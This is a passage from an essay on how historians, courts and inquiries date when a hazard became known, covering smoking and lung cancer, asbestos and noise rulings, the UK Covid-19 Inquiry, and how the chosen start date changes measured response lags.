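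Geneticists eventually found variants on chromosome 15 that affect both smoking and lung cancer, so Fisher was partly right. But *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* (2026) reports that, among people who smoke the same amount, the odds ratio for cancer is only 1.7 for those with two copies of the variant compared with those with none. Even if every smoker had two copies and no non-smoker had any, this difference alone would make smokers appear to have less than twice the risk of non-smokers.

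The reply also looks stronger now because statisticians have improved it. A hidden factor must meet Cornfield's two conditions to explain the whole association, but meeting both exactly is not enough. In *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, Ding and VanderWeele (2015) considered a factor that was 10.73 times as common among smokers and multiplied their risk 10.73 times, matching the ratio Hammond and Horn had found for smoking. Such a factor could account for a ratio of at most 5.63, which leaves smokers with nearly twice the risk of non-smokers. To explain a ninefold ratio completely, a factor would have to be about 17.5 times as common among smokers and multiply their risk about 17.5 times, if the two links were equally strong. A reader who knows this result will find Fisher's 1959 position even less plausible than Cornfield's readers had reason to.

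### The standard of proof in 1964

Several bodies declared the case proved before the Surgeon General's committee met. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* (Parascandola, Weed and Dasgupta, 2006) quotes an American study group that in 1957 called the causal link established "beyond a reasonable doubt". Surgeon General Leroy Burney called excessive smoking one of the causes of lung cancer that year, and in 1959 he called it the principal cause of the increase in the disease. The editor of the *Journal of the American Medical Association* published a rebuttal, also in 1959, according to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *AMA Takes No Stand Against Smoking*. In March 1962 the Royal College of Physicians reported that people who smoked 25 or 30 cigarettes a day were about 30 times as likely as non-smokers to die of lung cancer, a figure quoted that month in *The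 case against the cigarette*.

The 1964 report came later partly because officials wanted one that nobody could dismiss. In June 1961 four health organisations asked President Kennedy for a commission on smoking. Burney's successor, Luther Terry, set up a committee of ten scientists, only one of whom was an epidemiologist. None had taken a public position on smoking, and the tobacco industry's trade body, medical associations and government agencies could each veto any candidate.

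The committee judged the evidence linking smoking to each cancer by five criteria: whether studies agreed (consistency), how large the risk was (strength), whether smoking was linked to this disease in particular (specificity), whether smoking came first (temporality), and whether the link fit what else was known (coherence). Parascandola and colleagues later pooled the case-control studies the committee used and compared the results with its conclusions.

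| Cancer | Odds ratio in case-control studies | Average mortality ratio in cohort studies | Did the committee call smoking a cause in 1964? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | 5.43 | 10.8 | Yes |
| Larynx | 4.52 | 5.4 | Yes, in men |
| Oesophagus | 2.38 | 3.4 | No |
| Bladder | 2.28 | 1.9 | No |

Scientists now accept that smoking causes all four. The committee avoided false alarms but missed two real hazards, and in 1982 a second committee still did not call smoking a cause of bladder cancer. Parascandola and colleagues call the 1964 threshold very high. Cornfield's formula suggests why a cautious scientist might have wanted a high threshold. A hidden factor can be far weaker if it has to explain a ratio of 2.4 rather than 9, and drinking or a person's job might plausibly be strong enough to explain the smaller ratio.

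Choosing 1964 as the year the lung cancer evidence became decisive therefore depends on an unusually strict standard and on a process that nearly went wrong. According to the Cancer History Project, the draft chapter on cancer overemphasized genetic and constitutional causes and was in disarray by late summer 1963. Leonard Schuman, the committee's epidemiologist, took 30 days off work to rewrite it.

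Others had already separated the standard for action from the standard for proof. Korteweg (1956), in *The Significance of Selection in Prospective Investigations*, wrote that mathematical proof would never be possible. Before acting against smoking, he wanted strong signs that it was an important cause and good reason to think it highly improbable that the main cause was something else. Cornfield and colleagues wanted more research but thought the evidence already sufficient for public health measures. Even Fisher thought it perfectly rational to give up smoking as insurance against a danger one could not measure, but he objected to governments frightening perhaps a hundred million smokers without being certain. Fisher and his opponents thus disagreed about how serious a false alarm would be, as well as how probable the harm was.

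### What historians make of the delay

The historians Robert Proctor and Allan Brandt, who have both testified against tobacco companies, argue that scientists had made the case by the early 1950s and that the industry then obscured it. Thun similarly writes in *When truth is unwelcome* that 1950 "should have been a very bad year for the tobacco companies", because within nine months five case-control studies linked cigarettes to lung cancer.

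Colin Talley, Howard Kushner and Claire Sterk argued in 2004 that there was a legitimate scientific controversy over whether smoking caused lung cancer until the early 1960s. In their account, which the lawyer's blog post summarises, the dispute led scientists to revise their idea of a cause and strengthened epidemiology. Tobacco companies would welcome the claim that the controversy was legitimate, but the three researchers did not write the paper for them. Emory University's school of public health funded the work. A recruiting agency for the industry had approached two of the three, who fell out with it when they realised they could not support its aims in court. The researchers also state in the paper that their findings contradict the industry's defence.

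The argument about changing standards is persuasive for 1950, when doctors had two large studies that used an unfamiliar method, along with an unexplained result on inhaling. It is much weaker for 1959. By then researchers had followed large groups of people over time, found the same excess risk, and answered the most serious rival theory with a calculation that anyone could check. The novelty of the method was no longer a good enough reason to withhold judgment on causation.

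Proctor and Brandt have the stronger case on when doctors should have warned people, because a warning did not require proof. That does not mean every expert who withheld a verdict in the early 1950s was foolish or dishonest. Fisher reports that Bradford Hill himself was at first "entirely unwilling" to claim that causation had been proved. But Hill's published paper called smoking "an important factor" in producing the disease, so Fisher may have exaggerated Hill's caution.

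### Manufactured doubt

Tobacco companies had a reason to prolong the disagreement, which makes contemporaries' views harder to use as evidence. In January 1954 the American companies announced a research committee in a newspaper advertisement, in which they promised to look into the health question and denied that there was proof against cigarettes. *Social Studies of Science and denialism* describes how companies paid for biased studies and hired well-known scientists.

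The committee's scientific director, Clarence Little, complained that Hammond and Horn had not taken account of sex, personality or previous infections, according to an interview reproduced in *Diagnosis* (2022). Since Hammond and Horn had studied only men, a difference between the sexes could not explain their result. Joseph Berkson, a respected statistician at the Mayo Foundation, had some of the same doubts as Little and went on disputing the evidence after 1964. The objections of an industry official and those of an independent statistician would have looked much alike to a newspaper reader.

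An analyst who wants to know what experts honestly believed cannot simply exclude everyone who took the industry's money, because companies also sought out people who already doubted the link. Suppose 8 of 20 prominent experts express doubt and 5 of those 8 receive industry funds. The share of honest doubters could then be anywhere from 15% (3 of 20), if the money changed all five minds, to 40%, if it changed none. Fisher was a paid consultant to British tobacco manufacturers, but *How can a top scientist be so confidently wrong?* (2022) reports Proctor's suspicion that he was naive and did not deliberately spread falsehoods. Fisher's argument about shared causes also fitted views on experiment and heredity that he had held for decades.

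Dates can help separate paid doubts from honest ones, which citation networks cannot do. The industry's committee cannot have produced the doubts raised before 1954, such as the *British Medical Journal*'s request for experimental evidence and Doll and Hill's own puzzlement about inhaling. Later objections deserve more suspicion if they repeat a point that someone had already answered.

Internal files that lawsuits later forced companies to release allow a more direct comparison between private belief and public statement. In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, surveyed the published research for the company and concluded that clinical data tended to confirm a link between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. His survey is especially useful for dating the evidence because he drew on papers that any doctor could read, and his employer had strong reason to prefer the opposite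 answer. It shows that an informed reader who did not know the outcome could find the public evidence persuasive before the first cohort results appeared.

In 1958 three scientists from the British tobacco industry toured American laboratories and reported that, with one exception, everyone they had met believed that smoking caused lung cancer. They had talked to a limited circle, but some of these people were employed or funded by the industry, which makes their near-unanimity more striking because the companies were still telling the public that the matter was open. This private report is probably a better guide to informed opinion in 1958 than the published debate.

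A 1969 memo from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson contains the most quoted sentence in these files, "Doubt is our product". The memo is strong evidence of the company's strategy that year. But a historian who uses it to explain why a doctor was unconvinced in 1950 is reading a later motive into an earlier period, when many doubters had no connection to the industry.

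## How courts and public inquiries fix a date

Historians of asbestos and smoking can leave the date in dispute, but a judge hearing an injury claim often cannot. If a company became blameworthy partway through the years of exposure, the judge has to say when, and has to give reasons that an appeal court can check. The result is the date of knowledge. (English lawyers also use the phrase for the day on which an injured person learned enough to sue, which is a separate matter.)

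### The rule against hindsight

English lawyers usually trace the rule to the Court of Appeal's decision in *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954). On 13 October 1947, an anaesthetist named Graham gave spinal injections to two men having minor operations at a hospital in Chesterfield. Both became paralysed from the waist down. The hospital kept its glass ampoules of anaesthetic in phenol, a disinfectant, because a needle that touched the outside of an unsterilised ampoule could carry an infection into the spine. The trial judge found that phenol had seeped into the two ampoules through cracks too fine to see.

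Graham knew that phenol would be extremely dangerous in the spine and examined every ampoule for cracks, but it had never occurred to him that a crack could be invisible. Specialists testified that competent anaesthetists in 1947 did not generally appreciate this risk, and the first British publication to draw attention to it was a 1951 textbook. Lord Justice Denning concluded, "We must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles." He added that a hospital that continued the practice after the textbook's warning could not complain if a court found it negligent.

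The injured men reasonably pointed out that some hospitals and the manufacturer dyed the phenol a deep colour so that any leak would show, and that American publications had mentioned colouring. The judges answered that Graham had never heard of the dye as a precaution, and that the only British paper anyone could find on storing ampoules this way did not mention it. A competent anaesthetist in Chesterfield in 1947 would not necessarily have known about the precaution, even though others did.

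*Roe* also shows how a court can use a bad outcome as evidence without letting it decide the case. Denning thought two paralysed patients were enough to require an explanation from the hospital. Once the hospital gave one, he asked only whether anyone had been negligent on the facts before the court. As in Wittlin's and Hedden's arguments, the outcome was weaker evidence once the facts were known.

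The court may have been wrong about the hazard. Denning noted that no experiment had reproduced such a crack. In 1990 the anaesthetist Christopher Hutter argued that the more likely cause was acid left in the hospital's steriliser after descaling. If he was right, the accident did not reveal the danger of invisible cracks, and the judges dated the knowledge of a risk that had not caused the injuries.

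### What a reasonable employer ought to have known

For injuries at work, English judges usually start from a test that Mr Justice Swanwick set out in 1968 in *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold*, a case about a worker who died of cancer after years of contact with mineral oil. A reasonable employer may follow the general practice of the industry unless common sense or newer knowledge shows that it is clearly bad. But the employer must keep reasonably up to date with developing knowledge, and may have to take more than the usual precautions if it knows more than the average employer about the risks. It must also weigh the likelihood and seriousness of injury against the effectiveness, cost and inconvenience of the precautions.

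That last step is the action threshold in words. The date of knowledge depends on the cost of the remedy as well as on the evidence, so two employers with the same evidence can have different dates.

| Ruling | Hazard | Who was exposed | Date the court chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Thompson v Smiths Shiprepairers* (1984) | Noise | Shipyard workers | 1963 |
| *Margereson v J W Roberts* (1996) | Asbestos | Children playing beside a factory | 1933 |
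| *Jeromson v Shell Tankers* (2001) | Asbestos | Ships' engineers | No later than 1951 |
| *Maguire v Harland & Wolff* (2005) | Asbestos | A shipyard worker's wife | Not before late 1965 |
| *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011) | Moderate noise | Knitting-factory workers | 1985 for two large employers, 1990 for the rest |

Everyone in *Thompson* accepted that noise deafens people, which shipbuilders had known for generations and treated as part of the job. Mr Justice Mustill therefore asked when a reasonable employer would have recognised that the problem had a solution, found suitable ear protectors, persuaded the men to wear them and put the scheme into effect. He settled on 1963, when the Ministry of Labour published the booklet *Noise and the Worker*. He held that, before then, an employer was not negligent in doing nothing while the whole industry did the same. The men received compensation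 only for the hearing they lost after that date.

In the ruling, 1963 is the year when doing nothing about noise became inexcusable by the standards of the trade, which were low because every employer had ignored the problem. The danger had become clear decades earlier.

*Baker* concerned quieter factories, where the noise averaged between 85 and 90 decibels over the working day and would damage the hearing of only a minority of workers. An official code of practice from 1972 had set the limit at 90. The trial judge held that an ordinary employer could rely on the code until the late 1980s, when a European directive made it clear that the limit would fall, and he fixed the date at January 1990. Two large companies had understood the remaining risk by early 1983. The judge gave them two years to act, so their date was 1985.

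In 2009 the Court of Appeal moved the date to January 1978 for everyone, because by then an employer could have worked out the risk from published tables. The Supreme Court restored the trial judge's dates in 2011 by three votes to two. The judges had the same expert evidence about the same factories, yet their dates were 12 years apart. They disagreed mainly about how far an employer may trust an official limit, and much less about what scientists knew. A lax official standard can therefore push the legal date to long after specialists have good evidence of harm.

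Awkwardly, the two-tier result also made the companies that had taken the trouble to understand the noise liable five years before those that had not. Swanwick's requirement to keep up with developing knowledge limits this advantage of ignorance, but *Baker* shows that some of it remains.

### Three asbestos dates

The dates fixed in the asbestos rulings span more than 30 years because the defendants and the kinds of exposure were so different. Arthur Margereson and June Hancock grew up beside the J W Roberts factory in Armley, Leeds, where they played in the dust around the loading bay. Both developed mesothelioma decades later. The trial judge held that from 1933 the company, part of the Turner & Newall group, should have foreseen some injury to the lungs of children who breathed dust much like that inside the factory.

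Nobody had linked asbestos to mesothelioma in 1933. The claims in *Margereson* succeeded because the law required only that the company foresee some kind of lung injury, and after Merewether's report the company plainly knew about asbestosis. This is a defensible rule for deciding who should pay compensation, but a historian could easily misuse the ruling as evidence that the danger of mesothelioma was foreseeable in 1933.

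When the Court of Appeal upheld the decision, the judges added that the information that should have alerted the company existed long before Margereson's birth in 1925. Their view matches Greenberg's in his dispute with Bartrip. But the remark carries less weight than the date the trial judge needed for his decision, because 1933 was early enough for both claims to succeed.

In *Jeromson*, the engineers were exposed to asbestos only occasionally, while repairing insulated pipes and machinery in ships' engine rooms. Lady Justice Hale reasoned that their employer could not assume this exposure was harmless, because it did not know how much dust was safe and could not control how much the men would breathe. Bartrip defends the officials of the 1930s on the ground that nobody had suggested that light or brief exposure was dangerous, whereas Hale treated the same gap in knowledge as a reason for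 care. Her approach seems better for an employer that could have sought advice cheaply, but it is harder to apply to a regulator that would have had to write rules for every trade.

Teresa Maguire developed mesothelioma after washing her husband's dusty work clothes in the early 1960s, when he worked for the shipbuilder Harland & Wolff. In October 1965 Muriel Newhouse and Hilda Thompson published a study of 76 mesothelioma patients from a London hospital, nine of whom had been exposed to asbestos only through a relative who worked with it. The *Sunday Times* reported the findings at the end of the month. The trial judge found for Mrs Maguire, but the Court of Appeal reversed this by two to one, because neither officials nor the industry had warned of any danger to families before those publications.

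The company had failed in its duty to her husband by exposing him to the same dust during the same years. The majority's date marks when a shipbuilder should have known of the danger to a worker's household. A specialist might have suspected it sooner, since Wagner's 1960 paper on mesothelioma in South Africa included people who had only lived near the mines. Lord Justice Mance, who dissented, thought that an employer who knew the dust was dangerous should have considered the people who would shake it out of the worker's clothes.

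Hindsight can also favour defendants. In *Bussey v Anglia Heating*, a trial judge rejected a plumber's claim because his exposure between 1965 and 1968 fell below limits that the Factory Inspectorate did not publish until 1970. In 2018 the Court of Appeal sent the case back. It said the judge should have asked what risk the employer ought to have foreseen in the 1960s, before the later limits could reassure anyone.

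### The American "state of the art" defence

In American product cases, the "state of the art" is the best scientific and technical knowledge available when a manufacturer sold the product. A company that uses it as a defence argues that nobody could have known of the danger at the time. In *Borel v Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court upheld a verdict for an insulation worker with asbestosis and mesothelioma. It held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert, so they had to follow the research on their products and test them. This standard is more demanding than the English one for employers, so it will usually give an earlier date for the same substance.

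In *Beshada v Johns-Manville* (1982), the New Jersey Supreme Court refused to hear the defence that the dangers of asbestos had been undiscoverable. It held manufacturers liable for failing to warn of those dangers even if the defence was true. The court reasoned partly that a trial about what scientists could have known decades ago would be slow, costly and confusing for a jury. In effect, the judges openly applied hindsight to spread the cost of injuries, without claiming that the companies had been at fault.

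Two years later, in a case about an antibiotic that discoloured children's teeth, the same court limited *Beshada* to the circumstances of that case. It let manufacturers use the defence but made them prove that the information had been unavailable. California's Supreme Court allowed the defence in an asbestos case in 1991. Where courts accept the defence, both sides need someone to tell the jury what experts knew in, say, 1940, and lawyers have increasingly hired historians to do so.

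### Historians as paid witnesses

Rosner and Markowitz (2009) give the fullest account of historians' work as expert witnesses in *The Trials and Tribulations of Two Historians*, which describes their testimony against companies in cases over lead, silica dust and vinyl chloride. In January 2005 a consultancy emailed Rosner on behalf of a client who wanted a historian to tell a jury what was known about lead paint between 1950 and 1980. The candidate "need not be a subject matter expert" but had to communicate well. Rosner and Markowitz were then preparing to testify for Rhode Island against the makers of lead pigment, and concluded that the industry was looking for someone to oppose them.

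Rosner (2009) reports in *Trials and Tribulations* that 57 historians had worked for the tobacco industry and that far fewer had testified against industry. The figure comes from Robert Proctor, one of the few who testified against industry, and Rosner says he does not intend a dispassionate analysis. The count is still useful evidence of how much companies valued a historical date, though it does not show that the 57 were wrong.

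The medical historian Peter English made the lead industry's case for a late date in an affidavit for a lawsuit by New York City. He argued that until the early 1950s people considered childhood lead poisoning rare compared with other poisonings and the main causes of childhood illness. Rosner and Markowitz built their case for an earlier date partly on company documents. Both accounts can be right, because doctors may have thought the disease rare while manufacturers had reports of it on file. In Baron and Hershey's terms, English described mostly Joint Information, while his opponents described Actor Information.

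Rhode Island won its case against the lead pigment companies at trial, but the state's Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2008, ruling that the companies no longer controlled the pigment when it was poisoning children. The court therefore did not need to decide when they had known of the danger.

In tobacco cases, companies have wanted an early date for public awareness that cigarettes were harmful and a late date for scientific proof. Proctor took the title of one of his articles, "Everyone knew but no one had proof", from this combined defence. It implied that smokers had taken the risk knowingly, because the public had heard about the harm for decades, and that companies had done nothing wrong by selling cigarettes while scientists still lacked proof. Both claims can be true, since popular suspicion can precede proof, but they rely on very different standards of evidence. A company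 making both treats folk wisdom as enough to inform a smoker but requires near-certainty before it has to warn one.

Defence lawyers have attacked the plaintiffs' historians. In a vinyl chloride case, chemical companies hired Philip Scranton, a business historian at Rutgers University, who accused Rosner and Markowitz of repeated breaches of professional standards in their book on the lead and vinyl industries. The companies also subpoenaed scholars who had reviewed the manuscript for its publishers. One side of the lawsuit commissioned Scranton's critique, and lawyers for the other side had helped to uncover documents the book relied on, so both need the same caution. Lawyers search company files for signs that the company knew of a hazard, so the documents they find are likely to make its staff look better informed, and more settled in their views, than they were.

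Historians disagree about whether the courtroom distorts their work. Rosner and Markowitz quote Morgan Kousser, who has testified in voting rights cases, as saying that witnesses dare not contradict their earlier positions because opposing counsel would use it against them. David Rothman, who testified for women harmed in radiation experiments, stood by his evidence but thought that testifying was not history, because lawyers frame narrow questions and leave out the wider context. Rothman's point matters more for dating a hazard. Cross-examination is good at exposing a false statement about a 1935 paper, but it is much less likely to reveal that readers at the time had a dozen other suspected poisons to worry about, since neither side has much reason to ask.

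### The Covid-19 Inquiry and early 2020

A public inquiry can fix a date without a lawsuit. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the retired judge Heather Hallett, published its report on political decisions on 20 November 2025. *‘Too little, too late’* (2025), in the left-wing newspaper the Morning Star, quotes Hallett's finding that governments should have recognised a "serious and immediate threat" before the end of January 2020. In *Module 2 Report*, a statement on the report's publication, Hallett calls February "a lost month".

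Later dates apply to stronger measures. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, it was clear by 13 March that the true number of cases was several times higher than previously estimated and that merely slowing the virus could overwhelm hospitals. The government advised people to limit their contacts on 16 March and imposed a lockdown on 23 March. The Inquiry holds that the lockdown should have come a week earlier, but also that quicker action before 16 March might have made it shorter or unnecessary. These findings are easier to reconcile if each date belongs to a different action. Preparing tests and plans in January was a small enough burden that a modest probability of disaster justified it, whereas confining a whole population required a much higher probability.

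Hallett says that ministers faced extreme pressure, had little data at first and often had no good option, so anyone judging whether they acted reasonably must put their decisions "into proper context". The experiments on mock jurors give little reason to think such a statement protects anyone from hindsight. Her reason for choosing the early date protects better, because it refers to what advisers knew at the time. She says that by that date, scientists advising each government had learned that China had many more serious cases than it was officially reporting, and that the virus had spread abroad.

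Documents from those weeks help to distinguish knowing about the virus from knowing that it was a threat. The BBC's *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story* reproduces an email that Jonathan Van-Tam, England's deputy chief medical officer, sent at the new year to the head of an advisory group on new viruses. He attached a bulletin about 27 pneumonia patients in Wuhan and wrote that officials were "tracking" the outbreak. The email shows only that the system for noticing outbreaks was working, though a critic could call it the first credible warning. Hallett sensibly puts her date about four weeks later.

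She also criticises the governments for taking a risk that turned out tolerably well, which someone with outcome bias would have overlooked. In her view, they had no detailed plan in 2021 for a variant that could evade vaccines, and the consequences would have been disastrous if Omicron had been as severe as earlier variants. Elsewhere her wording does rely on knowing the outcome, as when she faults the governments for failing to appreciate "the level of risk and the calamity that the UK faced". Ministers in February 2020 could have estimated the level of risk, but "calamity" describes what the risk later became, so it belongs with Danto's narrative sentences.

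Hindsight probably did not inflate the loss in this case. All four governments knew that, in the reasonable worst case, the virus would infect up to four in five people and cause a great many deaths. Unlike the factory inspectors of 1906, they already had an estimate of the harm at least as bad as what followed.

The most disputed part of the report is its estimate that a lockdown one week earlier would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July 2020 by 48%, or about 23,000. The wording varies between documents. Hallett's statement says "the evidence suggests" the figure, the short summary says modelling "shows" it, and the executive summary said modelling "has established" it. Humpherson (2026), in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, raised this last phrase with the Inquiry on behalf of the Office for Statistics Regulation. Connah (2026), the Inquiry's secretary, replied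 that the regulator was not questioning its conclusions about the timing of lockdowns. A spokesperson later accepted that "established" was too definitive.

A simple calculation shows how uncertain the number is. The two figures imply about 48,000 deaths in the period. Suppose that infections were doubling every *d* days before the lockdown, and that starting a week sooner would have shrunk the whole wave in proportion. Then

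share of deaths avoided = 1 − 2^(−7/*d*)

If infections were doubling every three and a half days, an earlier lockdown would have avoided 75% of the deaths, or about 36,000. If people had already cut their contacts enough to slow the doubling time to 14 days, it would have avoided 29%, or about 14,000. The Inquiry's 48% corresponds to a doubling time of just over a week.

Johnston (2026) reports a similar objection in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, an article for the right-leaning broadcaster GB News. In it, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson argue that the model mixes the effect of an earlier legal order with that of earlier voluntary changes, and that many people were already travelling and meeting less before 23 March. They also point out that the Inquiry criticised ministers for confusing scenarios with forecasts, and then presented a scenario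 as history. Both objections are fair, but they concern the size of the loss from delay, not whether ministers had good reason to act on 16 March.

Other critics dispute the Inquiry's balance. *Analysis of UK Covid Inquiry*, an open letter from academics hosted by Collateral Global, a group critical of lockdowns, accuses the Inquiry of bias and notes that it originated in legal petitions from bereaved families. *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (Wood, Wit and colleagues, 2024) argues that official statistics tended to overstate the risk from the virus and understate the risks of the measures against it. If that is right, a lockdown risked more harm than ministers were told, and they needed stronger evidence to justify one. Boris Johnson, who was prime minister at the time and has an interest in the verdict, called the Inquiry "hopelessly incoherent", according to Nation.Cymru's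 *Johnson says Covid inquiry that criticised chaos in his government ‘muddled’* (2025).

### What a legal date can show

A court's date has better support than most dates in histories of hazards. Each side has a strong incentive to find documents that hurt the other, opposing lawyers cross-examine witnesses, and the judge has to state the standard and explain how the evidence meets it. A reader who disputes the decision in *Baker* can find the exact step at which the judges disagreed, but few histories let readers locate a disagreement this precisely.

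Many of these dates are only limits, however, because a judge usually needs to decide only whether the defendant should have known of the hazard by the time the claimant was exposed. *Roe* shows that anaesthetists were not expected to know of invisible cracks in 1947. *Jeromson* shows that a shipping company should have known enough about asbestos by 1951, but the engineers' claims gave the judges no reason to ask about 1941. An analyst who counts the response lag from 1951 is counting from the year one engineer started his job, which may be later than the year the company should have known.

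Courts fix a date in order to decide who should pay, so the date also reflects industry custom, official guidance and the cost of precautions, which have little to do with the strength of the science. The underlying findings in a judgment, such as what a textbook said or what a company's doctor reported, are more useful for dating evidence than the court's date. An analyst can often take those findings and apply a different standard to them.

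The greatest limitation is that the law reports contain almost no false alarms to compare with the real hazards. People sue when they have been hurt, so no judge has had to decide when a manufacturer should have known about a danger that turned out not to exist. Public inquiries are freer to examine false alarms. In 2010 Deirdre Hine reviewed the British response to the 2009 swine flu pandemic. Officials had at one stage planned for as many as 65,000 deaths, but fewer than 500 people died. She judged the response proportionate and effective, although much of the vaccine went unused. Hallett's standard for January 2020 would be easier to assess if someone also applied it to the first weeks of the swine flu pandemic and to outbreaks that faded before they reached Britain.

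## How the start date changes the measured delay

Historians and policy analysts, unlike judges, usually want a start date so that they can report how long an institution took to act. The response lag is the time from the start date to the date of that action, and the analyst chooses both dates. For asbestos in Britain, dates that serious writers have used give lags from one year to 101 years.

### One history, several lags

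| Hazard | Start date | End date | Lag in years | What the interval measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | 1898, Deane's report | 1931, first British regulations | 33 | From an inspector's remark about lung injury to the first binding rules |
| Asbestos | 1924, Cooke's paper on Nellie Kershaw | 1931, first British regulations | 7 | From a published medical case to the first binding rules |
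| Asbestos | 1930, Merewether and Price's survey | 1931, first British regulations | 1 | From a survey of workers to the first binding rules |
| Asbestos | 1898, Deane's report | 1999, British ban on white asbestos | 101 | From a remark about lung injury to a ban on the last kind in use |
| Asbestos | 1960, Wagner's paper | 1999, British ban on white asbestos | 39 | From strong evidence of mesothelioma to the same ban |
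| CFCs | 1974, prediction of ozone loss | 1987, Montreal Protocol | 13 | From a chemical theory to the first treaty limits |
| CFCs | 1985, report of the ozone hole | 1987, Montreal Protocol | 2 | From observed damage to the first treaty limits |
| Infant sleeping position | 1970, front against back | 1991, British campaign | 21 | From the first significant result to new national advice |
| Infant sleeping position | 1986, front against all others | 1991, British campaign | 5 | The same, with a different comparison group |

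The three lags that end in 1931 involve the same officials and regulations, yet a delay of 33 years suggests neglect or pressure from employers, while one year hardly needs explaining. Calendar years are also too imprecise for measuring short lags. The table shows one year between Merewether and Price's report and the regulations, but the actual gap was 21 months.

The end date affects the measured delay just as much. The European Environment Agency counts 100 years from Deane's report to the British government's decision in 1998 to ban white asbestos, a year before the ban itself. An analyst who thinks the 1931 rules protected too few people could stop at the wider regulations of 1969, which would lengthen the delay after Merewether and Price's survey from one year to 39.

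The lag from 1960 to 1999 is also 39 years, but the two dates concern different kinds of asbestos. Wagner's patients came from a district that mined blue asbestos, which Britain banned in 1985 along with brown asbestos. The 1999 ban covered white asbestos, and specialists disagreed for much longer about how far it causes mesothelioma. For blue asbestos alone, the lag is 25 years, from 1960 to 1985.

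For CFCs, the two start dates mark a prediction and an observation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that CFCs would destroy ozone, and in 1985 Joe Farman and colleagues reported severe losses over Antarctica each spring. *Scientific Consensus Redux*, a 2010 *Reason* article by Ronald Bailey, a critic of precautionary regulation, reports that the US National Research Council halved its estimate of the eventual ozone loss between 1979 and 1982, to between 5% and 9%. A government that followed the official estimates therefore had less reason to act in 1982 than in 1979. Someone who reads only that the world waited 13 years may assume that the evidence grew stronger throughout. The United States had already banned CFCs in aerosols in 1977, so that cheaper step came only three years after the prediction.

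Both start dates for infant sleeping position come from a calculation that nobody made until 2005. The lags therefore measure how long the data existed before the advice changed, and so how much time a prompt review might have saved. They do not measure how long officials ignored a known result.

The delays for smoking and Covid-19 also depend on the start date. The Surgeon General's report of 1964 came 25 years after Müller's study, 14 years after the papers of 1950 and five years after Cornfield's review. The Covid-19 Inquiry thinks governments should have recognised a serious threat by the end of January 2020, 52 days before England's first lockdown. It thinks the scale of infection was clear on 13 March, only ten days before the lockdown.

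Measuring the delay in years also gives every year equal weight, though some years of delay do far more harm than others. The British asbestos industry grew so much that a year's delay in the 1950s probably harmed many more people than a year's delay before the First World War.

Comparing two institutions avoids the problem of the start date. Dutch parents began to stop putting babies to sleep on their fronts in 1987, so Britain was four years slower whether the count starts in 1944, 1970 or 1986. The European Environment Agency notes that the United States banned the synthetic hormone DES as a growth promoter in cattle by 1979, eight years before the European ban. Such comparisons show who responded more slowly to much the same evidence, but not whether either was too slow. The second to act could also learn from the first.

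### The Late Lessons volumes

The European Environment Agency published *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* in two volumes, in 2001 and 2013. It is probably the best-known attempt to identify when early warnings appeared across many hazards. The first volume has 14 case studies, arranged by the date of the first warning. The Agency asked each author when the first credible scientific warning appeared, what regulators and others then did or failed to do, what this cost, and what later decision-makers could learn. It also told them to judge by "the spirit of the times", though experiments on hindsight bias suggest that such instructions do little to reduce the bias.

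Measuring from the first warning also makes the lag longer. As historians search more archives, the date of the earliest known warning can move back but is unlikely to move forward. If someone found a similar remark about asbestos from 1890, the lag would grow by eight years, even if no official had ever read it.

The wording of the question can also affect the start date. In slides on the project by the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013), the question is "When was first plausible early warning?" A warning can be plausible without being credible or scientific, so an author who followed that wording strictly could choose an earlier date.

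The 2001 volume supports more than one start date for asbestos. Its preface gives 1898, but in its conclusions the European Environment Agency treats mesothelioma as an example of ignorance before 1959, and the respiratory disease and cancers together as a risk with known probabilities only from 1965. The lags from these dates to the 1999 ban are 101, 40 and 34 years. The lags do not contradict one another, because they measure different things, but readers are more likely to remember the longest.

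Most of the authors had taken part in the events they described. Farman, who wrote the chapter on CFCs, had discovered the ozone hole. Greenberg had helped set up the first register of mesothelioma cases, Michael Gilbertson had campaigned to clean up the Great Lakes, and Peter Infante had carried out the first study to follow workers exposed to benzene. The European Environment Agency discloses this involvement and says it would only have approached people who had studied their subject extensively.

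Participants often know which documents mattered and can explain technical disputes that an outsider might miss. But someone who spent years trying to convince officials that a hazard was real has a personal reason to think the evidence was already clear. The Agency also asked for short chapters, which left little room for the reassuring reports that contemporaries read.

The 2013 volume again set its authors seven questions and had the case studies peer reviewed. In its introduction, the European Environment Agency says that the historical chapters on real hazards show "more than sufficient evidence for much earlier action". The volume also covers mobile phones, nanotechnology and genetically modified crops, whose risks were still in dispute. Those chapters may be more useful for studying hindsight bias, because their authors had to judge the evidence without knowing the outcome.

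The first volume includes one quick response, the removal of a pump handle in London during the cholera outbreak of 1854. The physician John Snow found that nearly all of 83 people who had died near the Broad Street pump had drunk its water. He recommended action on 7 September, and the authorities removed the handle the next day. The lag is one day if measured from his recommendation, but five years if measured from 1849, when Snow first published his theory that dirty water spread cholera.

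Most experts at the time blamed bad air, and the Royal College of Physicians had called Snow's theory "untenable". Robert Koch did not announce the discovery of the cholera bacterium until 1884. If the start date is the year scientists could explain the link, the lag is minus 30 years, because officials removed the Broad Street pump handle in 1854. The European Environment Agency reasonably defends that decision, arguing that a mistake would have done little more than anger some residents.

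### Why true warnings alone mislead

The 2001 volume includes only hazards that proved real. That selection makes sense for a book about missed opportunities, but it makes the early evidence look much more reliable than it was.

Suppose that 100 warnings appear, all equally credible at the time, and that 20 prove true. A well-informed contemporary would give each warning a 20% chance of being true. A historian who studies only the 20 true ones will see no failures, and may conclude that evidence of that kind was decisive. The evidence against that conclusion is in the other 80 warnings, so reading the 20 more carefully will not correct the mistake.

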